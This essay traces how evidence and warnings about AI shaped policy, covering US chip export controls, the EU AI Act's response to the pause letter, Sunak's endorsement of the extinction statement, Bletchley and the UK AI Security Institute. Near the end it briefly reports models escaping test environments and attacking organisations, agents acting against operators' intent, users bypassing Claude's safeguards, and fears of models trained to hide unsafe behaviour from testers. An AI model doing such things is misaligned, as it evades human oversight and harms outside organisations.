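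Reasoning about compute seems to have affected how far the policy went more than whether there would be one. Khan's earlier plan was to deny China the machines for making advanced chips, so that Chinese AI developers would keep depending on American suppliers. By 2021 some officials had decided that dependence was not enough, because nobody knew what a large enough stock of the best chips might make possible, so they set out to stop sales of the chips themselves. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, announced the new aim in September 2022, saying that America must keep "as large of a lead as possible". The same speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), listed computing, biotechnology and clean energy as "force multipliers" for other technologies.

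Measurements alone did not persuade the government, either. Buchanan said that in 2021 he believed AI would keep improving with more computing power but could not prove it. With Sullivan's support, he and a few colleagues spent about two years promoting the idea within the government while most of their superiors were busy with COVID-19, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Sullivan also relied on expert judgment, but he got it privately from his own staff.

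The scaling laws also did not show officials which chips to ban. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to the rule with a new chip for China whose performance came right up to the limit. The administration tightened the controls in October 2023, using a measure of performance density that Buchanan now wishes it had used from the start.

### From a curve to a decision

Growth in training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, may mean that machines are becoming more able or just more expensive. OpenAI acknowledged in 2018 that heavy use of compute sometimes merely exposed the shortcomings of current algorithms, and it listed important advances that had needed very little, including the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. Officials who tracked only the largest training runs would have missed the transformer, because the experiment that introduced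 it in 2017 used 0.089 petaflop/s-days. That was only about 15 times as much as AlexNet had used five years earlier, in a period when the largest runs grew 300,000-fold.

The next step, inferring ability from compute, requires interpretation. A scaling law helps, but a minister cannot tell from an 11 per cent fall in loss whether the next model will be able to write a working computer virus. Benchmarks are more informative because they test particular skills, but someone has to think of the right skills to test. This is still a problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know when to restrain AI development, but it concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that the study of how AI might cause disaster is at an early stage.

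Even a perfect forecast of ability would not show that the ability was harmful, and people have drawn very different policy conclusions from similar curves of compute growth. In 2018 OpenAI treated its curve as a reason to start work on safety and malicious use. When it extended the data in 2019, it advised policymakers to consider more funding for academic AI research, because experiments were becoming expensive. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that hardware and skilled engineers had become strategically important. More recently IFP, a think tank that promotes innovation, used an estimate of fivefold growth a year to argue that America should be able to build enormous data centres within five years. They all read the data correctly but disagreed about what to fear, which measurements of compute cannot resolve.

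Measurements of harm require fewer steps to prompt a response. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial face-analysis systems and found that how well they worked depended on a person's sex and skin type. The finding directly identified a fault, and each faulty product had a known maker. IBM responded directly and updated its system, as Whittlestone and Clark recount. In 2019 a US government laboratory tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems for similar faults, but nobody could run such a test for extinction.

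Somebody also has to be responsible for acting on a trend. A global trend describes the work of many laboratories in several countries, and health, trade and science ministers can each regard it as a colleague's problem. The paper reporting it may not specify what should be done, or by whom.

The American officials who planned the export controls could supply every step between measured trends and policy. Scaling laws linked compute to model ability. The officials did not need a new theory of harm, because policymakers in Washington already agreed that a stronger Chinese military was undesirable. The Bureau of Industry and Security already had legal power over exports, and the chips came from a supply chain that depended on American technology. No American agency had comparable power to stop a laboratory in San Francisco from training a model.

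The controls also depended less on the forecast being right. Suppose that scaling continues with probability *p*, and that a policy is worth *A* if it does and *B* if it does not. The policy is worth adopting when

*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* > 0.

If *A* and *B* are both positive, the value of *p* does not matter. McGuire described the controls this way to the Council on Foreign Relations, saying that officials who disagreed about the scaling laws all expected the policy to be worthwhile "no matter what". But the controls cost American companies sales and risked Chinese retaliation, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". A pause on domestic training is much harder to defend as worthwhile whether or not scaling continues. If scaling had stalled, a government that imposed a pause would have held back its own companies for little benefit.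 *B* would then be negative, so a minister would need some confidence in their estimate of *p* and in the argument that more capable systems would be dangerous.

### An experiment with state legislators

Officials may respond more to words than to technical evidence. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested part of this idea in a field experiment in late 2021 (*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, 2023). Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of them. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the control emails described the think tank's background. They measured engagement by recording whether recipients clicked on links to further material and whether they signed up for and attended an online seminar.

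Stories and expert information each raised politicians' engagement by roughly 30 per cent compared with the control. Schiff and Schiff, in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, present the two as equally effective. The result suggests that politicians respond to both, even on a subject as complicated as AI, rather than only to stories or only to expertise.

The experiment's strengths are its sample size and its use of real legislative offices. The Schiffs also registered their plan in advance, which left them less room to pick out flattering results afterwards. But a click takes only a few seconds and shows little attention, and an aide may have made it. The experiment does not show whether either kind of email changed anyone's opinion or vote.

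In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer explains how he tested whether briefings affected the positions lawmakers took in a southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills, met about 75 legislators, and briefed each on four of the bills, chosen at random. He could then compare their positions on those bills with their positions on the rest. The center reads the evidence as showing that lawmakers do follow informed expertise. Zelizer worked for a caucus inside the legislature and met legislators in person, so they had more reason to trust him than they would an email from a think tank.

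Neither experiment extends easily to Sunak or Biden in 2023. A head of government has advisers to filter and explain technical material, and can summon the chief executive of OpenAI to a meeting. The Schiffs' recipients heard from an organisation they may not have known, a year before ChatGPT, while governments in 2023 heard from Hinton and Bengio after months of news about chatbots. The Schiffs also compared stories with expert information from the same sender. The scientists' warnings were expert statements, often with a story or comparison attached, so they do not fit neatly into either group. The Schiffs did not test whether the lack of charts would help or hurt such warnings. That would have required sending some officials a compute curve signed by Hinton and Bengio, and other officials a plain warning with the same signatures.

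## How the European Parliament took up the pause letter

On 17 April 2023, less than four weeks after the date on the pause letter, the twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published a reply. They shared some of the letter's worries but rejected some of its claims, so their reply is a useful example of how lawmakers can pay attention to a warning without fully agreeing with it.

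The idea of agenda-setting comes from research on newspapers. In 1972 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw found that the news media strongly influenced which subjects people thought about but had less influence on what people thought about them, as Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) recount in *Setting the AI Agenda*. The same distinction applies to officials. An official pays attention to a warning if it leads them to spend time on its subject that they would otherwise have spent on something else, and agrees with it if they believe that its claims are true or its request is right. A senator can call a hearing to rebut a warning, and a government can agree with a warning while paying it little attention, as Britain did with the long-term risk of AGI in its 2021 strategy.

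It is easy to check that a committee discussed AI, but harder to show that it did so because of a letter, since that requires knowing what the committee would have done otherwise. The AI Act is a good test case because the EU's institutions published or circulated drafts both before and after the pause letter.

### The reply of 17 April

Two of the twelve, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, were the bill's rapporteurs, the members who lead Parliament's work on a law. Eight were shadow rapporteurs, who follow a bill for their political groups, and the remaining two had drafted other committees' opinions on it. The twelve came from five groups, ranging from the Greens to the conservative ECR, and anything they all supported was likely to end up in Parliament's draft.

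Twelve Members of the European Parliament wrote that they "took note" of the pause letter and accepted what they called its core message, that powerful AI was evolving rapidly and needed "significant political attention". This was a generous reading of the letter, whose main request was that laboratories stop training their largest models. The members did not repeat that request. They asked companies to take more responsibility and to be more open with regulators, and they invited other countries, including undemocratic ones, to show restraint.

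Their one definite promise was a set of rules within the AI Act for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Biden to convene a global summit on AI. European and American officials were to agree on a preliminary agenda at the next meeting of their joint forum, the Trade and Technology Council. Britain, however, convened the summit that took place that November.

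One reason the members gave was "exponential performance improvements over the last year" in AI that generates complex content, but they gave no figure, source or measure of performance. Training compute had grown exponentially, but performance need not grow as fast. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, a year's growth in compute, roughly fourfold, lowers a model's loss by only about 7 per cent. The members were probably describing what they had seen chatbots do, and nothing in their reply suggests they were thinking of compute.

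Swedish politicians seem to have been at least as wary of the more alarming claims. Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI. They kept the 74 that were really about it, and three coders sorted these by whether the main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Academics wrote 31 of the articles, politicians wrote 14, and companies and non-profits wrote most of the rest. Articles about AI became much more common from January 2023, and those about short-term risks, such as biased face recognition, increased most steeply. Only eleven articles made a long-term or existential risk their main argument, and none of these were by politicians or computer scientists.

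The researchers concluded that academics, not politicians, were leading the Swedish debate. The sample is small, though, and the coders divided the articles among themselves without reporting any check on how often they would have agreed. In the breakdown of risk by type of author, the counts for several groups do not match their totals; those for politicians add up to 12, not 14. Opinion articles also leave out the twelve members' committee work. Still, the increase began two months before the pause letter, which suggests that ChatGPT is the likelier cause.

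### From a promise to a law

The European Commission proposes EU laws. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopt their own version, and negotiators from the three institutions then agree on a common text. The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 regulated AI by its use, with strict duties for uses it considered high-risk, such as managing critical infrastructure. A model without a specific purpose did not fit this scheme, and the 108-page draft used the word "chatbot" once. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, the draft effectively exempted developers of general-purpose models from several requirements.

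That count comes from *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, for which the Reuters journalists Coulter and Mukherjee interviewed four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks. Parliament's negotiators worked out their new rules in 11 days in April. On the day of the reply to the pause letter, Tudorache and Benifei proposed that companies be required to disclose the copyrighted material they used to train generative AI. Axel Voss, another of the twelve, wanted companies to ask for permission first, but his colleagues thought this too restrictive. Svenja Hahn, who had also signed, called the final compromise "innovation-friendly" because it did not classify the models as high-risk. One of the first results of the promise was a copyright rule, which the pause letter had not requested.

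Two committees adopted the draft on 11 May by 84 votes to 7. Under it, companies that supplied foundation models would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and register their models in an EU database. For generative models like GPT, they would also have to disclose that AI had produced the content, design the model so that it did not generate illegal material, and publish summaries of the copyrighted training data. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act*, mentioned neither the pause letter nor extinction. The full Parliament adopted its position in June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

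Later in June, more than 160 executives, from companies including Renault and Meta, signed an open letter arguing that the law would harm Europe's competitiveness. RTÉ reported that LeCun signed it too. In November, eight months after the pause letter, three of the EU's largest governments, France, Germany and Italy, proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models, the kind of AI the pause letter was about. This would work through codes of conduct, initially with no sanctions. In their joint paper, described in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), the governments attributed the risks to how people apply AI, not to the technology itself. A group of experts protested in a letter to the three leaders that their resistance to enforceable rules put Europe's lead in AI regulation at risk (Atomium-EISMD, 2023).

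The Council's presidency drafted a compromise in a note of 28 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023). The draft moved the rules into a separate part of the Act on general-purpose AI models. All providers would have to evaluate their models, keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the models, respect copyright law and summarise their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the draft identified partly by training compute, would also have to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. A new AI Office inside the Commission would enforce these duties.

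Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 37-hour final round, according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

### Did the pause letter produce the chapter?

Six months after publishing the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed the EU's strengthened draft first among the events "since then". "Since" is accurate. A claim that the letter produced the chapter on general-purpose models needs much more:

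1. Before the letter, Parliament's negotiators did not plan special rules for these models.
2. The letter changed their minds.
3. The rules they then wrote survived into the final Act.
4. Without the letter, the Act would not have contained such a chapter.

In February 2023 Tudorache told Reuters that the Act would not cover generative AI in depth, and that he was "more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator". But on 14 March he and Benifei presented proposals for general-purpose AI, Meyer (2023) reported in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*. The proposals would have required OpenAI to submit its systems to outside audits of performance, predictability and safety, and to document any risks it could not reduce. The rapporteurs defined general-purpose AI as a system "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.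 Parliament later defined a foundation model in almost the same words, as quoted in Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*.

The pause letter is dated eight days after those proposals, so it cannot have changed the rapporteurs' minds about whether to write rules. The spread of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for why they changed their minds between February and mid-March. The twelve members wrote that the "widespread public access to powerful AI", together with its recent improvement, had prompted them to reflect on their work, and they mentioned the pause letter only after that.

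The December deal kept transparency requirements that Parliament had originally proposed, according to OPI's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The part of the chapter that most resembles the pause letter is the extra set of duties for the most capable models. The presidency's draft justified these duties partly by saying that nobody may know or understand such a model's outputs when it is developed and released. The letter had made a similar complaint, that even the makers of AI systems could not understand or predict them. But Parliament's summaries of its position describe duties for foundation models generally, with no separate class for the strongest. The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit also came between the letter and the presidency's draft, and either could have had more influence than the letter.

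The Council's earlier text is the main reason to expect that the law would have had some chapter on general-purpose AI even without the letter. National governments agreed on the text on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their officials must have done most of the drafting before the chatbot was public. The press release *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022) explains that some of the requirements for high-risk AI would also apply to general-purpose systems that companies might build into high-risk products. The Commission would work out the details later, after a consultation and an impact assessment. This was weaker than Parliament's rule, which set duties directly in the law, but it guaranteed that the negotiators would have to discuss general-purpose AI.

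According to the presidency's note of November 2023, both institutions had added their provisions to distribute responsibilities more fairly along the "AI value chain", the companies between the developer of a model and its final user, and they seemed "motivated by the same concerns". A small firm that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-4 cannot easily check how OpenAI trained the model, so it makes sense to give OpenAI some of the duties. A legislator could accept this argument without fearing that AI might escape human control.

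Other people were asking for much the same rules. In April 2023 Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West, Timnit Gebru and other researchers argued in a policy brief that Europe should regulate general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle and not exempt its original developers. The twelve lawmakers published their reply after this brief, according to SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023). Gebru had co-written a public criticism of the pause letter for neglecting present harms, so she and its signatories were pushing Parliament in a similar direction for different reasons. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, also lobbied directly. In July it sent the negotiators recommendations that praised Parliament for placing most of the responsibility on the builders of general-purpose systems (Future of Life Institute, 2023).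 If the institute influenced the final text, its lobbying may have contributed more than its letter.

The claim that the letter produced the chapter therefore fails, though the letter may well have sped up the work. Tudorache was "positively surprised" at how easily the parties agreed in April, and a prominent public warning could have helped members who wanted stricter rules. Coulter and Mukherjee first describe ChatGPT's popularity and calls for regulation by Thierry Breton, the EU's industry chief, and then say the pause letter "took it up a notch". But the only certain effect of the letter is the reply, and the record doesn't show how many of the 11 days, or which of the duties, would have been different without it.

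### Why Washington reacted more slowly

American officials showed less interest at first. TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington*, published the week the letter first made news, reported that policymakers were not rushing to respond. Senator Gary Peters, who had led a hearing on AI earlier that month, made no statement. When a reporter asked about the letter, White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles from the year before, and said that a comprehensive process was already under way.

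Two policy experts objected to the letter in comments to TechTarget. Chris Meserole of Brookings thought it wrongly assumed that governments needed an entirely new regime, when they could upgrade efforts they had already begun. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, feared the letter would shift the debate from making AI safe to stopping it.

The comparison is a little unfair to Washington. TechTarget looked for a response there after a few days, whereas the twelve MEPs published their reply nearly three weeks after the first news reports. Parliament might have looked just as quiet at the end of March. The White House met with AI companies on 4 May, only 17 days after the MEPs' reply.

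Parliament still had an advantage because it was already negotiating a bill, so Tudorache and Benifei could address a new concern by adding an article. The members knew the subject and met regularly about it, and The Next Web reported that the committee hoped to agree on a position by 26 April. An American senator with the same concern would have had to write a bill, find co-sponsors and persuade a committee to consider it. The White House could revise its blueprint, which was not binding.

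In March, before the pause letter, Meyer had written that the AI Act's slow progress might prove useful. The Commission's proposal was almost two years old and already out of date, but Parliament was still amending it when ChatGPT arrived. If Parliament had finished in 2022, the twelve could only have asked the Commission to propose another law, because Parliament cannot formally propose one itself. Europe's quick response owed much to this accident of timing, so it is weak evidence that Europeans found the letter more convincing. The letter's own effect is also hard to isolate, partly because legislators amend an open bill for many reasons at once.

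### The rules in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Commission could not investigate companies, order them to make changes or fine them until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. It can now demand information and access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission says in its guide to these powers, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, that it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use the powers where talking is not enough.

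EU law has moved towards the pause letter on at least one point, since developers of the most advanced models must now address loss of control. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists this danger alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The presidency's draft definition of systemic risk in November 2023 mentioned national security and public health but not loss of control.

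The EU has delayed much of the original bill. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content. While the package was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay would not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The rules for those models, a late addition to the bill, have therefore taken effect before the high-risk rules that the Commission originally built it around.

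The AI Office may not have enough staff for enforcement. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

The AI Office's first serious challenge came from accidents during model testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests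 for information. On 9 October the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had so far only requested information and was "currently assessing" the answers (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

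The Commission may not have the power to punish either company, because the Act exempts research. The presidency's draft of November 2023 excluded research, development and prototyping before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but several lawyers doubt the law reaches that far. If the lawyers are right, the EU can regulate a model once a company puts it on the market but has much less control over work in the laboratory, which is where the pause letter wanted work to stop.

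## How heads of government adopted the extinction statement

On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak quoted the whole sentence of the extinction statement with approval, in the same speech in which he explained why Britain would not rush to regulate AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had quoted it six weeks earlier. Sunak's response was nearly the reverse of that of twelve members of the European Parliament, who in April had promised rules for powerful AI but distanced themselves from the pause letter's more alarming claims.

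### Endorsement, attention and commitment

One test of whether an official has endorsed a warning, or only paid attention to it, is whether he could have said the same thing while privately thinking the warning was nonsense. A prime minister who promises to look at a risk has shown only attention, because he can look carefully and then dismiss it. If he tells the public that leaders have a duty to act on the risk, he can't dismiss it later without contradicting himself.

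A commitment is a promise specific enough that others can show if the government breaks it, such as a promise to spend a set sum, act by a certain date or introduce a bill. Endorsements seldom bind anybody in this way, but opponents can quote them to a minister who does nothing, and civil servants can cite them when they ask the Treasury for money.

The extinction statement was unusually easy to endorse because it specified neither a probability nor a particular remedy. A leader could agree that the danger should be a priority alongside pandemics while calling it unlikely and opposing every law that might reduce it.

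### Sunak from March to October 2023

In the white paper of 29 March, Sunak's ministers left AI to existing regulators and general principles. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, called the pace of AI development "staggering" at the time, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, but the white paper's main message was that Britain welcomed innovation.

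Eight weeks later Downing Street was using different language. Sunak met the three chief executives on 24 May, and the Guardian reported that their joint statement was the first time No 10 had acknowledged an existential risk from AI. But in the statement the government wrote only that Sunak and the executives had discussed such threats, not that it agreed AI posed them, and it defended the white paper as an "agile response".

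TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised his visitors at the meeting by saying he wanted to discuss the risks of AI. It says he invited them to a safety summit that Britain was planning for November, and that each of them agreed to let British officials examine new models before release. TIME also reports that Sunak asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, although the Center for AI Safety did not publish the extinction statement until six days later. TIME's two sources may have mixed up the dates, or Sunak may have heard about the statement while it was still collecting signatures. If TIME is right about the invitation, he was planning the summit before the public had seen the statement.

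By 31 May, Sunak had shared the statement on Twitter and told broadcasters that he wanted people to be "reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this". STV News also reports that he had raised AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Japan and planned to raise it with President Biden the following week.

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. In the press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, UK Government officials wrote that dozens of experts had warned the week before that AI might endanger humanity "in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons". The experts had signed a weaker statement, which compared only the priority these risks deserved. Officials mentioned the warning as background without endorsing it. Sunak therefore committed to hosting a summit that autumn before he had clearly endorsed the reason for it.

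He spoke more warmly at a technology conference in London a few days later. He said that the pioneers of AI were themselves warning about "the most extreme risks of all", and that leading on AI therefore also meant leading on AI safety.

Sunak gave the statement his full endorsement on 26 October, in a speech at the Royal Society published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak 2023). He began with the risks of chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime. He then said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, and quoted the extinction statement. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over this and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act, because the consequences would be extremely serious if it did and many of the biggest developers were themselves warning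 about it.

Sunak was therefore endorsing the statement's claim about priority while denying that the disaster was likely, which is consistent, because a small chance of a very large loss can justify some expense. Suppose that a policy costs *c* and lowers the probability of a disaster by *d*, and that the disaster would cause a loss *L*. The policy is worth its cost if

*d* × *L* > *c*.

If a government also values each of Britain's 67 million lives at £2 million, roughly the figure British officials use when deciding whether to make a road safer, *L* is about £134 trillion. A £100 million programme is then worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, which a minister could accept without being alarmed.

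But the same calculation would justify much more expensive measures, including strict licences for AI companies, as long as they made extinction slightly less likely, so it can't explain why Sunak stopped where he did. His other reasons for not rushing to regulate were that he believed in encouraging innovation on principle and doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The pause letter had cited the same lack of understanding as a reason to stop building.

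Sunak relied almost entirely on testimony. He cited the signatories and an assessment by the intelligence services, which his government published along with its own paper on the risks of frontier AI. He also said that each new wave of AI would have better chips and more computing power. Sevilla and colleagues had measured this trend, but Sunak gave no figure for it.

### Von der Leyen and Guterres

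Von der Leyen quoted the sentence on 13 September in her annual State of the Union address to the European Parliament (von der Leyen 2023). AI was one of many subjects in a long speech that also covered Ukraine, migration and Chinese electric cars. She introduced the quotation by saying that Europe should not underestimate "the very real threats", and added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated. Her endorsement was less guarded than Sunak's because, unlike him, she did not call the danger unlikely.

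Von der Leyen also asked Parliament and the national governments to adopt the AI Act, which they were already negotiating, as soon as possible. For the rest of the world, she proposed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Scientists, technology companies and independent experts would use it to assess the risks and benefits of AI. Just as the IPCC cannot make anybody cut emissions, such a panel could not stop a laboratory from training a model, but it could compile the evidence that the extinction statement had left out. Von der Leyen was trying to speed up European AI as well as make it safe, and in the same part of the speech she announced that AI start-ups would get access to Europe's supercomputers.

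By Sunak's summit in November, von der Leyen thought the debate had moved on. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen 2023) she recalled her idea of a climate-style panel and set out four more practical aims: independent scientists with the means to test AI, international testing standards, reporting of every serious incident, and an alert system. She compared incident reporting with aviation, where airlines make their errors public and investigators follow them up. She also told the other leaders they needed binding rules and powers to intervene. By then Sunak had taken up the climate comparison too, and had proposed an expert panel to report on the state of AI science.

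António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, leads no government, but he cited the warnings sooner than von der Leyen did. On 12 June he told reporters that the alarm bells over generative AI were "deafening" and that the loudest came from its developers. In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (Guterres 2023), he described the scientists as declaring AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, which again went further than the sentence they had signed. "We must take those warnings seriously," he said. He added almost immediately that generative AI must not distract people from the damage digital technology was already doing. He spent most of the briefing on its main subject, hatred and lies online.

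He went further on 18 July, when Britain convened the UN Security Council's first debate on AI. He told the council that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks, and that without action leaders would be "derelict in our responsibilities to present and future generations". This endorsed the warning, since he could not have said it if he thought the creators were wrong. He also said that AI posed the kind of long-term global risk that countries are meant to reduce together under the UN Charter. To show how quickly AI was spreading, he said that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months.

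Guterres offered less action. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres 2023), he welcomed calls for a new UN body and named the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IPCC as possible models. These would produce very different bodies, since the atomic agency inspects nuclear sites and the IPCC only reviews research. He himself set up only an advisory board, which would report on the options by the end of the year.

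### The summit at Bletchley Park

Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. About 100 people from 28 nations were expected to attend, according to Fortune (2023). Sunak invited China despite objections, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. The guests also included Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and several other countries that had no seat in the main forums for AI policy, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*.

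Twenty-eight governments, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, whether intended or not, but they did not mention extinction. This milder form of the scientists' warning won the support of two rivals who agreed on little else about technology. The declaration imposed no duty on any company. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, supported the summit but wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the declaration was "relatively thin on detail".

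The discussions were calmer than Sunak's speech might have suggested. Delegates discussed misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, unexpected model abilities, loss of human control, and the effects of AI on jobs, inequality and discrimination. CSIS reports that they regarded current systems as fairly easy to control and not as an existential risk. They also agreed to define a set of decisions that people should never hand to an AI system. The signatories of the extinction statement could have accepted all of this, since they had not claimed that the models of 2023 were an imminent threat to human life.

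A smaller group of governments agreed with the companies that governments would get early access to new models for testing, but Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, found that the agreement gave few details. The delegates also planned further meetings in South Korea and France. Martin thought these meetings mattered more than they seemed to, because they gave governments and large companies deadlines, which both tend to work to.

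### The AI Safety Institute and its later history

Britain's main gain from 2023 was a new organisation, the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models and studies their risks. It began in April as Sunak's Foundation Model Taskforce, a month before his meeting with the executives. Its founders modelled the taskforce on the unit that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and Sunak turned it into the institute in November. It had £100 million of public money, about ten times the budget of the American institute founded at the same time, according to TIME.

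The institute had no legal power over the companies. In June Sunak had announced that they would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, but nobody had settled what the phrase covered. British officials asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that allow anyone who has them to run a model and study its inner workings. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, other governments would ask for them too, and each extra copy would increase the risk of theft. The officials dropped the request when they realised they could run most of their tests by chatting with the models, and later admitted in private that asking had been a mistake.

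The companies could also have watched the tests, since the models ran on their computers. Some researchers feared that a company that knew the questions could train its model to hide unsafe behaviour. TIME reported a compromise in which the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. The testers asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, argued that a model that could give detailed laboratory advice about harmless viruses could also give it about dangerous ones.

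By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public launch. A test of Google's Gemini Ultra found no significant new risks. In joint tests with the Americans, the institute found that users could routinely get around the safeguards on a version of Anthropic's Claude. Irving said that such tests could identify dangers but could not show that a model was safe. The institute often did not publish its results or say whether the companies had acted on them, so outsiders could not judge how much it had improved safety.

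Sunak lost the general election of July 2024. The new Labour government had promised binding regulation for the few companies that make the most powerful models, but had not brought a bill to Parliament by January 2025. Sunak had promised in 2023 that the AI Safety Institute would study "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious threats such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not focus on bias.

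The institute has kept growing. In October 2026 the government gave it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), more than Sunak's taskforce had received at the start. It has also begun to produce trend data of a kind the scientists' warnings lacked. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. That is more than a fivefold increase each year. He also reported that AI agents had acted in ways their operators had not intended, in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute.

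On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, gave a parliamentary committee a warning much like Sunak's. He said that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction, and he too said he did not want to be alarmist. Sunak had relied on outside scientists and company heads, but Burnham quoted his own officials. The institute had written to him that it believed AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". It had also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

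Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and the use of AI for good. The institute will publish proposed international standards beforehand, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office, and Burnham has offered other countries the institute's help. He is also setting up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

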